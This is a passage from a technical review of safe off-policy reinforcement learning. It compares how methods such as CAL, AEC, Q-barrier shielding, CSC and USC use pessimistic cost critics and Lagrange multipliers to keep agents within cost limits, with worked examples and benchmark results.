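The shortcut example shows the damping. With the same start, the same step sizes and ρ = 0.01, the robot's cost peaks at 34.2, falls to 20.4 and then rises only to 27.2, against 35.8, 14.1 and 33.4 with the ordinary multiplier. (A ρ of 0.01 is enough here because the costs are in the tens and the rewards are small.)

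Wu and colleagues support this with a result about "energy", which they adapt from a 1987 paper by Platt and Barr. Write f for the expected reward and g for the bound minus the limit, both as functions of the policy's parameters π. In the proof, the energy is

½‖dπ/dt‖² + ½(dλ/dt)²

so it is high when the policy and the multiplier are changing fast. At the limit, its rate of change works out as −(dπ/dt)ᵀ A (dπ/dt), where

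A = −∇²f + (λ + ρg)∇²g + ρ∇g(∇g)ᵀ

The proposition is that if ρ is large enough, the energy falls steadily in a neighbourhood of any locally optimal policy. This is because the last term of A penalises movement across the limit, and a large ρ makes that penalty outweigh any unhelpful curvature in the reward or the cost.

In the shortcut example, f and g are linear in p, so both curvature terms vanish and A is 900ρ. Any positive ρ therefore makes the oscillations in the cost die out. Without the quadratic term, A is zero, the energy never changes, and in continuous time the cost oscillates forever.

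The proof assumes that if the limit binds at the best policy, the best λ there is strictly positive, which means that relaxing the limit slightly would increase the reward. It also assumes that the best policy is a strict local maximum of the reward among policies exactly at the limit. Under these conditions, the quadratic term does not move the local optima. The proof also treats learning as continuous and the estimates as fixed functions of the policy, whereas real training takes noisy steps while the critics change. Because g contains the bound, the proposition guarantees that the policy settles near the estimated limit, but not that the estimate is right.

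With the settings in the code, most of the control early in training comes from the quadratic term, which makes the penalty work much like a switch at the estimated limit. The multiplier starts at about 0.69 and changes by roughly 0.03% per update, so it needs more than 2,000 updates to double. With ρ = 10, the effective weight doubles at once if the bound is 0.07 above the limit and falls to zero if it is 0.07 below.

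Such a steep response amplifies noise and might be expected to cause oscillation. The code's default batch contains only 12 stored steps. If the bound varies between states with a standard deviation of 2, the batch average varies by about 0.6 and the effective weight by about 6. The optimiser, Adam, limits the effect of this variation because it rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. A very large weight therefore mainly changes the direction of the policy update, towards lower cost, and increases its size much less.

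Unlike *SGPC*, whose second multiplier keeps its value once the policy is safe, CAL stops pushing the policy to reduce cost almost as soon as the bound falls below the limit. The margin between the bound and the true cost protects the agent in CAL, but it disappears as the critics come to agree. If they agree on a value that is too low, nothing remains to constrain the policy's cost.

### Does the disagreement fall?

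According to Wu and colleagues, a steadier policy keeps visiting the same states and actions, so data on them accumulate and the critics converge on the true cost. The upper bound then falls towards the true cost, which allows the policy's actual cost to rise to the limit.

They tested this on Hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit, and on PointButton2, in which a robot has to press the right buttons among many obstacles. They compared CAL at k = 0.5 with versions that used the bound alone, at k = 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. CAL's reward and cost varied much less, both within and between runs. It also had far fewer violations during training than the bound alone, even at k = 2. On these tasks, damping reduced training violations more than raising the pessimism from k = 0.5 to k = 2.

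The critics' standard deviation fell towards zero on both tasks, and the bound approached the cost that the researchers measured by running the policy. This fits the explanation, although critics can agree and still be wrong. The measured cost is better evidence, but Wu and colleagues plot it only for these two tasks.

The plots also show that early in training, the bound overestimated the cost on Hopper, as intended, but underestimated it on PointButton2, so the agent had no safety margin when it had learned the least. Wu and colleagues attribute the underestimate to sparse costs, which make the cost values hard to learn.

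In Hopper, the cost is the agent's speed, so every stored step provides information about cost. In PointButton2, most steps have zero cost. At the permitted rate of 2.5%, about 74% of batches of 12 steps contain no unsafe step. The code also starts all the critics with small weights, so their first predictions are close to zero and to each other. For example, if the true discounted cost is 2.5 and four critics predict 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, their mean is 0.45 and their standard deviation is 0.11. The bound is then 0.51 at k = 0.5 and 0.67 at k = 2, and k would have to be about 18 for the bound to reach the true cost.

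### Benchmark results

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on nine tasks with six random seeds each. Five tasks came from Safety Gym (PointButton1, PointButton2, CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1), and four used MuJoCo robots with speed limits (Hopper, Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid). Training lasted between 100,000 and 500,000 steps. They used a faster version of Safety Gym with shorter episodes, so their costs are not directly comparable with those from the standard version.

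The off-policy baselines were SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier, WCSAC (which constrains the average over the costliest 10% of outcomes) and CVPO. CVPO first computes an improved policy and then fits the agent's policy to it, which avoids the usual alternation between policy and multiplier. Wu and colleagues report that CAL clearly outperformed all three on every task at these small sample sizes. CAL also compared favourably on training costs, which they measured separately for each quarter of a run.

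The results appear as curves and box plots without a table of final values, so the exact gaps are hard to determine. By default, the public code runs one test episode per evaluation, with a deterministic policy. If the published curves used that setting, each point averages only six episodes, which is few for tasks where costs vary widely.

#### Varying k, ρ and the number of critics

The most direct evidence for pessimism comes from setting k to zero, which removes only the added deviation and keeps the ensemble and the quadratic penalty. Violations increased significantly on the three tasks tested. On PointButton2 and CarButton1, the agent never settled on a policy within the limit, so averaging and damping were not enough on those tasks. Larger values of k, up to 2, generally lowered both test and training costs, but the highest values also lowered the reward.

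Cheng and colleagues' ALGD met its cost limits with a plain average of six critics. This does not contradict CAL's results, because ALGD's diffusion policy differs too much from CAL's policy, but the two findings suggest that an upper confidence bound is one of several ways to meet the limit.

Setting ρ to zero caused severe swings that hurt both reward and safety. Raising it through 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 reduced the swings but also slowed reward growth, because a large penalty makes the policy less likely to test the estimated limit. CAL has few settings to tune, which Wu and colleagues count among its advantages, but the right ρ varied a hundredfold across tasks, from 10 on most to 100 on Ant and 1,000 on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Some of this variation must reflect the scale of the rewards and costs.

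More critics generally meant lower cost. The effect was small on Hopper and PointButton2 and larger on CarButton2, a harder task. Part of the effect may come from the formula, because dividing by E understates the spread in a small ensemble. With independent errors, k = 0.5 adds about 0.28 of a single critic's error with two critics, 0.40 with four and 0.45 with eight, so adding critics increases the pessimism slightly even when k stays the same. Wu and colleagues warn of the extra computation, but according to the instructions for *CAL*, the effect on running speed is insignificant because the software computes all the critics together.

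#### Against on-policy methods

Wu and colleagues also compared CAL with five on-policy methods, giving each 5 million steps, 10 to 50 times as many as CAL had. On every task, CAL's reward was comparable to the highest final reward among the on-policy methods. IPO, which adds a barrier that rises steeply near the limit, earned more on several Safety Gym tasks but did clearly worse on the MuJoCo robots. No on-policy method met the limit on all nine tasks.

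Even an agent exactly at the 2.5% limit would take 125,000 unsafe steps over 5 million steps, compared with 5,000 over the 200,000 steps that CAL used on PointButton2.

Kuznetsov makes the same argument more generally in *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-policy*. He tested six off-policy algorithms in 30 Safety-Gymnasium environments and found that they had better safety metrics than on-policy methods at the same level of performance. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, by contrast, describes off-policy methods as struggling to stay within their limits. Both can be true, because Kuznetsov compares methods at equal performance, and a method can look good on that comparison while still exceeding a fixed limit.

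#### Twenty updates per step

CAL's sample efficiency comes partly from a high update-to-data ratio. It made 20 updates per environment step on most tasks, 10 on Humanoid and 40 on HalfCheetah. At 20 updates per step, 200,000 steps require 4 million updates of the policy and all the critics. The baselines mostly ran at their lower default ratios, so the main comparison mixes the effects of CAL's design and of extra training on the same data.

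As a control, Wu and colleagues trained CAL and the off-policy baselines on Hopper and PointButton2 with 1, 10 and 20 updates per step. More updates increased the baselines' rewards but did not improve their compliance with the cost limit. A plausible reason is that extra updates give the policy more chances to exploit errors in the critic before new data correct them. Pessimism and averaging would reduce what the policy gains from those errors.

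The control supports the claim about safety, at least on two of the nine tasks. But it weakens the claim about reward, because if the baselines get more reward with more updates, some of CAL's lead in reward on the other tasks may come from the number of updates per step. PointButton2 is the fairest comparison in the main results because SAC with the PID multiplier also ran at 20 updates per step there.

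Anyone who repeats the experiments should check the settings, because the paper and the public code disagree on several.

| Setting | Paper | Public code |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per step, Safety Gym | 20 | 10 |
| Updates per step, HalfCheetah | 40 | 20 |
| Cost critics, Safety Gym | 6 | 4 |
| Cost critics, MuJoCo | 4 | 8 |
| k for PointPush1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| k for Humanoid | 0.5 | 0, with pessimistic targets |

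Later work has kept CAL's augmented Lagrangian more readily than its upper confidence bound. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* credits CAL with strong safety and sample efficiency at a high update ratio. It reuses the augmented Lagrangian, which it calls "essentially an enhanced constraint violation penalty", but estimates cost with a different kind of critic.

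### The advertising trial

Wu and colleagues also tried CAL on a real advertising platform, where the policy bids for slots on behalf of advertisers. Each advertiser sets a target return on investment, which is the revenue it wants for the money it spends. The policy chooses a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 that scales each bid. Its reward is the total that advertisers pay, and the constraint is that they reach their target returns.

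The trial covered 47,244 advertisers and 204.8 million bidding records over four weeks. The algorithm could update the policy only between weeks, after the platform had collected that week's 51.2 million records. A bad policy would therefore run for a whole week, so caution matters more than in a simulator that allows updates after every step. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers rotated each advertiser among policies from the different algorithms.

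The table shows payments, which Wu and colleagues rescaled for confidentiality, and then the rate at which each method violated the return targets. CUP is an on-policy method that makes a cautious correction towards the limit after each policy improvement.

| Method | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | 656.31 / 30.55% | 372.51 / 23.04% | 208.65 / 18.15% | 226.37 / 17.26% |
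| CUP | 433.33 / 31.86% | 116.89 / 22.63% | 59.47 / 20.88% | 95.80 / 19.50% |
| CVPO | 374.38 / 31.66% | 92.23 / 23.44% | 25.20 / 21.38% | 51.06 / 20.52% |
| SAC with PID | 367.82 / 32.30% | 105.12 / 25.77% | 29.71 / 23.12% | 58.22 / 23.07% |
| WCSAC | 270.23 / 30.43% | 96.38 / 25.51% | 0 / 22.57% | 25.61 / 22.70% |

CAL brought in the highest payments every week. Its violation rate was the lowest in weeks 3 and 4, while WCSAC had a slightly lower rate in week 1 and CUP in week 2. The payments can be used to rank the methods, but ratios such as "more than twice as much" probably mean little. WCSAC's payment of exactly 0 in week 3 is the lowest figure in the table, which suggests that the rescaling subtracted a constant.

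Violations fell for every method over the four weeks, so much of the decline from 30.55% to 17.26% can't be due to pessimism. In the last two weeks, CAL beat the next-best method by 2 to 3 percentage points. The trial didn't test CAL with k = 0, so it can't show how much of that advantage came from the bound.

In the final week, CAL still violated the targets about one time in six. Better cost estimates might not have prevented these violations. Wu and colleagues state the constraint for each advertiser separately, but the algorithm they describe uses a single multiplier that responds to an average over a batch. Advertisers who exceed their targets can therefore offset others who miss theirs, even if the estimate of the average is accurate or pessimistic.

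## Taking the largest estimate, and adjusting the ensemble during training

The simplest way to get a pessimistic estimate from several cost critics is to take their highest prediction. The number of critics then sets the level of pessimism, and there is no constant to tune like the k in CAL's mean plus k standard deviations.

### How the maximum grows with the ensemble

If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the higher of two predictions exceeds the true cost by 0.56σ on average. The average excess rises to 1.03σ with four critics and 1.27σ with six. Adding critics to make the estimate more reliable therefore also raises it. CAL's bound at k = 0.5 grows much less and never averages more than 0.5σ above the true cost.

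The table applies the maximum to the earlier example of four actions that each have a true cost of 26, with a limit of 25 and σ = 2. The third column gives the k at which CAL's bound would add the same amount on average.

| Critics | Average excess for one fixed action | Equivalent k | Average estimate for the action with the lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.29 | 26.7 |
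| 6 | 2.53 | 1.46 | 27.3 |

With two critics, the maximum doesn't quite cancel the bias from choosing the lowest estimate. With four, it more than cancels it.

### Pessimism in the target and pessimism at use

CAL adds its margin only when it uses the estimate, in the policy and multiplier updates. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a method that learns from a fixed dataset, also applies its upper bound at use, when it extracts a policy from the trained critics. An algorithm can instead put the maximum into the training target:

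target = c + γ max Q_c(s′, a′)

If taking the maximum adds an excess m at every backup, the excess builds up as underestimates do and approaches γm/(1 − γ), which is 99m when γ = 0.99.

With four critics and σ = 0.02 (under 1% of the robot's discounted limit of 2.5), taking the maximum only when the estimate is used raises the estimate by 0.02. Taking it in the training target raises predictions by 0.2 after ten backups, 1.3 after a hundred, and eventually 2.0. The robot would then seem to reach its limit at a true discounted cost of about 0.5, or roughly 5 unsafe steps per episode instead of 25.

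This calculation assumes that the policy ignores predicted cost when choosing actions. If the policy always takes the action with the lowest estimated cost, each backup also includes an underestimate, which compounds in the same way. The next table gives the eventual error in both cases for four actions with the same true cost.

| Estimate in the target | Policy ignores cost | Policy only minimises cost |
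|---|---|---|
| One critic | 0 | −2.0 |
| Maximum of two | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| Maximum of four | +2.0 | +0.6 |

A real policy falls between the two columns and moves between them as λ changes. Taking the maximum of two critics' estimates could therefore overestimate cost early in training, when the penalty is low, and underestimate it later. Applying pessimism only when the estimates are used avoids large compounded overestimates, but it lets the critics' own underestimates compound.

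### Adaptive Ensemble C-learning

In *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested how the penalty affects bias in the cost estimates on Hopper with a speed limit. They trained SAC with the multiplier fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, and took the minimum, average or maximum of two cost critics' predictions. The estimates were too high at some settings and too low at others, and no single rule worked at every setting.

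Adaptive Ensemble C-learning (AEC) trains N cost critics and uses an integer K to vary how many of them contribute to the target. The algorithm drops the K lowest predictions if K is positive, or the |K| highest if K is negative, and averages the rest. With ten critics, K = 9 gives the maximum, K = 0 the plain average and K = −9 the minimum.

The signal for changing K comes from measured costs. The algorithm runs the current policy from a random starting state and adds up the discounted cost that follows each step. It then averages the difference between the critics' predictions and these measured costs, and a PID controller converts that error into a new K. K should rise when predictions are too low and fall when they are too high. (With positive gains, the printed formulas for K and for the multiplier both move in the wrong direction, so anyone implementing them should check the signs.)

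AEC therefore aims for an accurate estimate, with no safety margin above it. It adds only enough pessimism to cancel an underestimate, and it lowers the target when the critics overestimate.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected error increases with K when M actions have equal true values and each critic's error is uniform between −τ and τ. Their printed lower bound at the maximum setting, γτ(1 + 2t), exceeds the largest possible error and has probably lost a minus sign. A direct calculation gives γτ(2t − 1), where

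t = M! / [(M + 1/N)(M − 1 + 1/N) … (1 + 1/N)]

For four actions, 2t − 1 is −0.19 with two critics, 0.07 with three and 0.63 with ten, so two critics may be too few to correct an underestimate even at the highest K.

Because K acts on the target, its effects compound too. With ten critics, σ = 0.02 and normally distributed errors, raising K from 0 to 1 adds only 0.0034 per backup but eventually raises predictions by 0.34, or 14% of the discounted limit. The full effect takes many backups to appear, so the controller could overshoot. Zhang and colleagues report similar performance with 10, 15 and 20 critics on Walker2d.

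The surrounding method is primal-dual, with a PID-controlled multiplier that weighs cost against reward. The policy update uses the critics' predictions without an added margin. To update the multiplier, the algorithm stores the first state of every episode and averages the predicted costs from those states. This average matches a limit on the whole episode, whereas a batch from the replay buffer would include states from the middle of episodes.

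Zhang and colleagues built AEC into SAC and into TQC, an off-policy algorithm whose critics predict a distribution of outcomes. The TQC version pools the values that make up the predicted cost distributions and drops the lowest or highest of them, which allows finer adjustments through K. The table gives average reward and cost over five seeds, with the highest reward among five on-policy baselines for comparison. In every case, the baseline with that reward had an average cost within the limit.

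| Task | Cost limit | AEC with SAC: reward / cost | AEC with TQC: reward / cost | Best on-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1,646 / 93.0 | 1,765 / 103.17 | 1,469 |
| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1,561 / 150.8 | 1,464 / 141.0 | 1,486 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 5,102 / 18.7 | 4,959 / 20.16 | 4,578 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 45.8 / 18.1 | 51.8 / 24.1 | 36.7 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 2,954 / 77.9 | 2,826 / 80.3 | 2,186 |
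| AntCircle | 50 | 3,636 / 48.3 | 4,022 / 49.7 | 763 |
| HumanoidCircle | 50 | 1,936 / 48.5 | 1,692 / 50.08 | 593 |
| PointGoal1 | 3 | 22.2 / 2.9 | 8.1 / 3.4 | 5.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 3 | 7.4 / 1.3 | 4.9 / 0.4 | 3.5 |

The SAC version kept its average cost within the limit on all nine tasks and earned more reward than every on-policy baseline. On some of those tasks, individual runs still exceeded the limit. On PointGoal1, for example, the cost averaged 2.9 with a standard deviation of 1.3 across seeds. The TQC version exceeded the limit on four tasks, but by more than 1% only on PointGoal1.

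It is hard to say how much of this comes from adapting K. When Zhang and colleagues replaced AEC with a plain average of the same number of critics, the learning curves on Walker2d and Swimmer fluctuated more. When they removed the buffer of first states, the cost ended far below the limit on Walker2d and far above it on Swimmer, so the buffer seems to account for much of the compliance. They didn't compare AEC with a fixed maximum inside the full algorithm, so constant pessimism might have done as well.

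The same K also applies to every state. An underestimate near obstacles can cancel an overestimate in open space, leaving an average error of zero. Gao and colleagues, who also adjust their pessimism using a measured error, argue that the harm from bias depends on the state, because underestimates in high-cost regions encourage the agent to explore those regions.

An algorithm that measures real costs could also use them to update the multiplier directly, without the critic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) did this after TD3's remedies failed to remove enough of the cost critic's bias to learn safe policies. Its policy update still depends on the critic.

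### Latent Q-Barrier Shielding

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, take the critics' largest cost estimate both when computing the training target and when using the critics. Their agent trains on many related tasks, then adapts to a new one with its network weights frozen, using only the history of what it has done and observed. At deployment, the method filters actions instead of adjusting a multiplier, so its results apply to how to combine critics and only indirectly to primal-dual training.

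The algorithm trains four cost critics. For each training target, it draws two at random and takes the higher prediction. It draws with replacement, so it picks the same critic twice a quarter of the time. For independent errors, this lowers the average excess from 0.56σ to 0.42σ. The discount factor at deployment is 0.999, which would let the excess compound far more than 0.99 would, but the cost targets stop bootstrapping at the end of each episode, so the episode's length limits the compounding. If the errors were independent and the policy ignored cost, the excess at the start of an episode would be about 12σ for 30 steps and 76σ for 200 steps.

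At deployment, the shield compares the highest of the four predictions for each candidate action with a threshold based on the unspent cost budget. In practice the threshold is 1.25 or 1.5 times that budget, which offsets some of the pessimism. For example, if 4 units remain and the factor is 1.25, the threshold is 5 (ignoring a conversion of units). An action with a predicted cost of 5 or less keeps its full weight, but the shield multiplies the weight of an action with a predicted cost of 6 by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. It then samples from the reweighted actions.

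Kwon and colleagues tested whether taking the maximum makes the critics' predictions more consistent from step to step. A step passes their Bellman check if its predicted cost is at least the cost just incurred plus the discounted lowest prediction among the candidate actions at the next step. The shortfall is how far the prediction falls below that sum, or zero if the step passes. Its units differ between tasks, so it can only be compared within a row.

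| Task | Steps that pass, mean of critics | Steps that pass, maximum | Average shortfall, mean of critics | Average shortfall, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169.0 | 67.19 |
| Point | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| Car | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.089 | 0.719 |

Taking the largest estimate helped on three tasks and hurt on two. It can hurt because it raises the prediction for the next step as well as the current one, so the shortfall grows if the critics disagree more about the next step. The check measures consistency rather than accuracy, so critics that overestimate every cost by the same amount can pass it. Both versions use the same trained critics, so the comparison tests pessimism when the critics are used, but not in the target used to train them.

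The number of critics affected both return and cost in SafeDarkRoom, a grid world with hidden hazards. SCARED, the method that supplies the agent's base policy, earned a return of 0.63 at a cost of 1.66. The shield with one critic, which has no pessimism, earned 0.77 at a cost of 1.24. Two critics gave a return of 0.84 and a cost of 1.36, and four gave 0.90 and 0.92. A single critic therefore achieved more than half of the cost reduction between SCARED and the full four-critic method. Cost rose between one critic and two, although taking the maximum of two estimates should make the agent more cautious. In this task, the most pessimistic version also had the highest return.

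On HalfCheetah, by contrast, the shield cut SCARED's average cost by 81%, from 1.84 to 0.35, but also cut its return by 39%. In about 20% of decisions made with budget remaining, none of the sampled actions had an acceptable predicted cost, and sampling more actions barely helped. Kwon and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned state representation made the shield too conservative there.

### When the critics agree and are wrong

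Taking the maximum helps only if the critics make different errors. If each critic is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the cost, and their errors are independent, the highest of four predictions is at or above the true cost 94% of the time. If the errors are normally distributed and the critics share half of their error variance, the figure falls to 80%, and using six critics raises it only to 86%. If they share all of it, the figure is 50% for any number of critics.

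Critics that learn from the same data tend to share errors. Unlike CAL's critics, those of Kwon and colleagues also share a training target and an encoder, the network that turns the agent's history into the critics' input. If the encoder gives a dangerous state and a safe one nearly the same representation, all four critics are likely to make the same mistake.

The worst case is a rare danger whose cost every critic estimates as near zero. For the four critics that predicted between 0.3 and 0.6 when the true discounted cost was 2.5, the maximum is only 0.6. Using this maximum in the target helps little, because there is almost no disagreement to compound. AEC's test runs could reveal the error if they happened to reach the danger, but its controller could do little to correct it, because dropping the lowest of several nearly identical predictions hardly changes their average.

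Some methods try to keep the critics' estimates different from one another. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) adds independent random noise to each reward critic's updates. For cost, it instead averages the upper tail of a predicted distribution. Noise can make critics differ, but it adds no information about events missing from the data.

*C-MCTS* (2023), a planning method that uses an ensemble of safety critics to rule out actions, addresses the remaining underestimates by collecting more training data. When the critics wrongly accept a dangerous action, the planner takes it in a simulator, and the resulting unsafe trajectory is used to train the next version of the critics. An agent that learns on a physical robot would have to take such actions in the real world to get the same data.

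## Raising cost estimates for untried actions: Conservative Safety Critics and its revision

An algorithm can make a single cost critic pessimistic by raising its predictions for actions that are rare in the data. This doesn't depend on disagreement between critics, so it still works when an ensemble bound fails because all the critics make the same mistake. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced CSC, a method based on this idea.

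CSC deals with catastrophic failures, such as a walking robot's fall. A failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step has a cost of 0. A policy's expected total cost is therefore its probability of failing in an episode, and d is the limit on that probability. The agent learns what a failure is only by failing, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that some failures during training are unavoidable.

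### The loss and its effect on predictions

The critic learns by minimising

½ E_data[(Q_c(s, a) − target)²] + α (E_data[Q_c(s, a)] − E_policy[Q_c(s, a)])

The first term is the usual bootstrapped training error. The second lowers predictions for the stored actions and raises them for the actions the current policy would take in the same states. The constant α sets the strength of this adjustment. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted the second term from conservative Q-learning by reversing its sign. Conservative Q-learning learns from fixed datasets and lowers reward estimates for unfamiliar actions.

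If the critic could set every prediction independently, the minimum would be at

Q_c(s, a) = target + α (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking the action and β(a|s) is the action's share of the stored data for that state. Suppose the robot can drive straight on or steer around an obstacle. It steered in 80% of the stored data, but the current policy drives straight on 60% of the time. The ratio is 3 for driving straight on and 0.5 for steering, so the loss raises the first prediction by 2α and lowers the second by 0.5α. Averaged over the policy's actions the predictions rise by α, and averaged over the stored actions they don't change.

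The increase in estimated cost disappears when the stored data match the current policy. It also depends only on how often the agent has tried an action, so a harmless new action gets the same increase as a dangerous one.

The push is part of the critic's training, so it compounds through bootstrapping. With γ = 0.99 and the same ratios in every state, an average push of α per backup eventually raises predictions by 100α. An α of 0.001 would add 0.1 to the predicted probability of failure, more than three times the limit of 0.03 that Bharadhwaj and colleagues used in their main experiments.

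### The policy update and the action filter

The policy update uses the advantage A_c(s, a), which is the prediction for an action minus the average prediction for the policy's actions in that state. If J_c is the failure rate measured in the latest batch of episodes, the constraint on the new policy is

J_c + (average A_c of the new policy's actions) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

A multiplier λ enforces this constraint, as in other primal-dual methods. A second constraint limits how much the policy can change in one update by capping the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between the old and new action probabilities) at δ.

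Subtracting the average cancels most of the accumulated push. In the example with α = 0.001, the two predictions are 0.101 and 0.0985 too high, but the advantages are off by only +0.001 and −0.0015. These small errors still matter because the constraint divides them by 1 − γ. If the new policy drove straight 70% of the time instead of 60%, its estimated failure probability would be 0.025 too high, which is most of the limit. The push therefore mainly discourages the policy from moving further from the stored behaviour.

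CSC also filters actions before the agent takes them. It draws an action from the policy and accepts it only if

Q_c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)(d − J_c)

With a limit of 0.03 and a measured failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002, a fiftieth of the policy's own failure rate, so even an accurate critic would probably reject most actions at the start of an episode. In practice, the algorithm draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, whether or not it meets the threshold, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

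Taking the lowest of 100 predictions brings back the minimisation bias. If the actions are equally risky and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest prediction is on average about 2.5 standard deviations too low. The upward push on the estimates has to offset this bias.

The filter also affects the data, because the buffer stores only the actions that the agent took. An action that the filter keeps rejecting therefore stays rare in the buffer. If the policy keeps proposing that action, the loss keeps raising its predicted risk. As a result, the agent might never try a safe action that the critic wrongly rates as risky, which would leave the error uncorrected.

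### The bound on failure during training

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the new policy's failure probability after each update. With probability at least 1 − ω,

J_c(new) ≤ d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ A_max/(1 − γ)²

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks as the agent collects more data and grows as ω gets smaller. Δ is the amount by which the push overstates the new policy's average advantage. A_max is the largest absolute value of the average advantage in any state. The last term accounts for the new policy visiting different states from the old one. If Δ is large enough to outweigh the two error terms, the failure probability stays below d throughout training.

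That condition is hard to meet. With the common choices γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times A_max. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use 2 as the worst case for A_max, which would require a Δ of at least 28. But they also cap the critic's predictions at 1, so Δ can't exceed 2. With these settings, the guarantee can hold only if A_max is far below its worst case. Smaller policy updates reduce the last term, but they also make successive policies more alike, which increases the α that the proof requires.

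The proof also assumes that every action the agent takes passes the filter, whereas the practical algorithm takes the least risky action even if none passes. The proof does not account for the neural network's errors either, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues name as the main reason failures still occur when the limit is zero.

Two further theorems cover longer training. If the limit tightens in proportion to 1/√t, total failures over T steps grow no faster than √T, so training for a hundred times as many steps raises the bound on failures about tenfold. The other theorem is that the constraint slows convergence only mildly. Its proof relies on λ decreasing at every update, which happens only while the estimated failure rate is below the limit.

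### The robot experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks, with four random seeds and episodes of 500 steps. In two navigation tasks, a point or a car had to cross a maze with traps and failed if it spent too long in the traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block across a table and failed if the block toppled or left a marked area. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk fast without falling. Because walking is hard to learn, every method started that task with a controller that could already stand.

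Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared CSC with four baselines: CPO, an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a fixed penalty of 10 per failure, and a safety critic that used an ensemble to measure its uncertainty. CSC cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with comparable or higher reward. CPO and the ensemble method also eventually reached almost no failures, but CSC got there much earlier in training. The comparison with the ensemble method is the most relevant to pessimism, because that method also had a safety critic and differed mainly in how it handled uncertainty. The 50% is the best case, and the typical reduction is harder to judge because the paper presents failure counts as curves.

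Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower growth in reward. Even with a limit of zero, the agent failed quite a few times early on, and the failure rate fell below the specified limits only after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps. During this period the critic has trained on few failures and probably still predicts little risk anywhere. CSC can raise these early predictions, but it has almost no data to show which actions should have higher estimates.

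### How too much pessimism weakens the gradient

A larger α gives more protection but can make the critic less useful to the policy. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) argues that CSC inflates cost estimates across whole regions, which blurs the boundary between dangerous actions and merely unfamiliar ones. The gradient that should guide the policy then becomes weak or points the wrong way.

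The gradient depends on how predicted cost differs between actions, so adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the gradient unchanged. Raising the predictions does harm when it adds more to low-cost actions than to high-cost ones, or when many predictions reach a cap.

Suppose steering closer to an obstacle raises the reward by 1 and the true expected cost from 1 to 5. At λ = 0.5, the net value of moving closer is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the policy steers away. If a critic predicts costs of 5.5 and 6 instead, the net value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the policy moves closer. Both estimates are too high, yet the policy is less safe at the same λ. The multiplier must exceed 2 for the policy to steer away, compared with 0.25 under accurate predictions. If both predictions reach a cap, they are equal, so no value of λ makes the policy steer away.

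By then the high multiplier also distorts choices in open space, where both actions are safe. At λ = 2, a false difference of 0.5 in predicted cost cancels a reward gain of 1. Bethell and colleagues likewise describe how inflated costs in safe regions overwhelm the reward signal and how a high multiplier makes nearly every action look unsafe.

### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell and colleagues' remedy, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), still raises cost estimates, but mainly for state-action pairs that are both uncertain and costly. It uses DDPG, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy, and needs only one cost critic.

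The method first gives each sample in a training batch an uncertainty score. Let g be the gradient of the critic's prediction for that sample with respect to the network's weights. The score is

u = gᵀ (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + κI)⁻¹ g

where the sum covers the batch and κ is a small damping constant (which Bethell and colleagues write as δ). The score is high if few other samples in the batch affect the same weights in the same way.

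For example, a critic with two weights might be trained on a batch of ten samples, nine with the gradient (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). With κ = 0.1, each of the nine scores 1/9.1 ≈ 0.11 and the other scores 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. A real network has far more weights than a batch has samples, so it can often adjust each prediction almost separately. With very little damping, nearly every score would then be close to 1, and the scores would hardly distinguish familiar samples from rare ones.

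Each sample's weight is log(1 + u), where u is its score, and the weight doubles if the sample's predicted cost is above the batch average. The nine familiar samples each get a weight of 0.10, or 0.21 if doubled. The unusual one gets 0.65, or 1.29 if doubled. Because u is always below 1 for samples in the batch, the weight can't exceed 1.39.

This weight multiplies a term similar to CSC's. For each stored state, the algorithm draws random actions from the whole action space and compares their predicted costs with that of the stored action. It combines the random actions' predicted costs using a log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum, so the highest predictions count most. Bethell and colleagues write that the loss should be higher when these alternatives look safer than the stored action, which would raise their predicted costs. The printed formula has the opposite sign and would lower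 them, so anyone implementing it should check the code.

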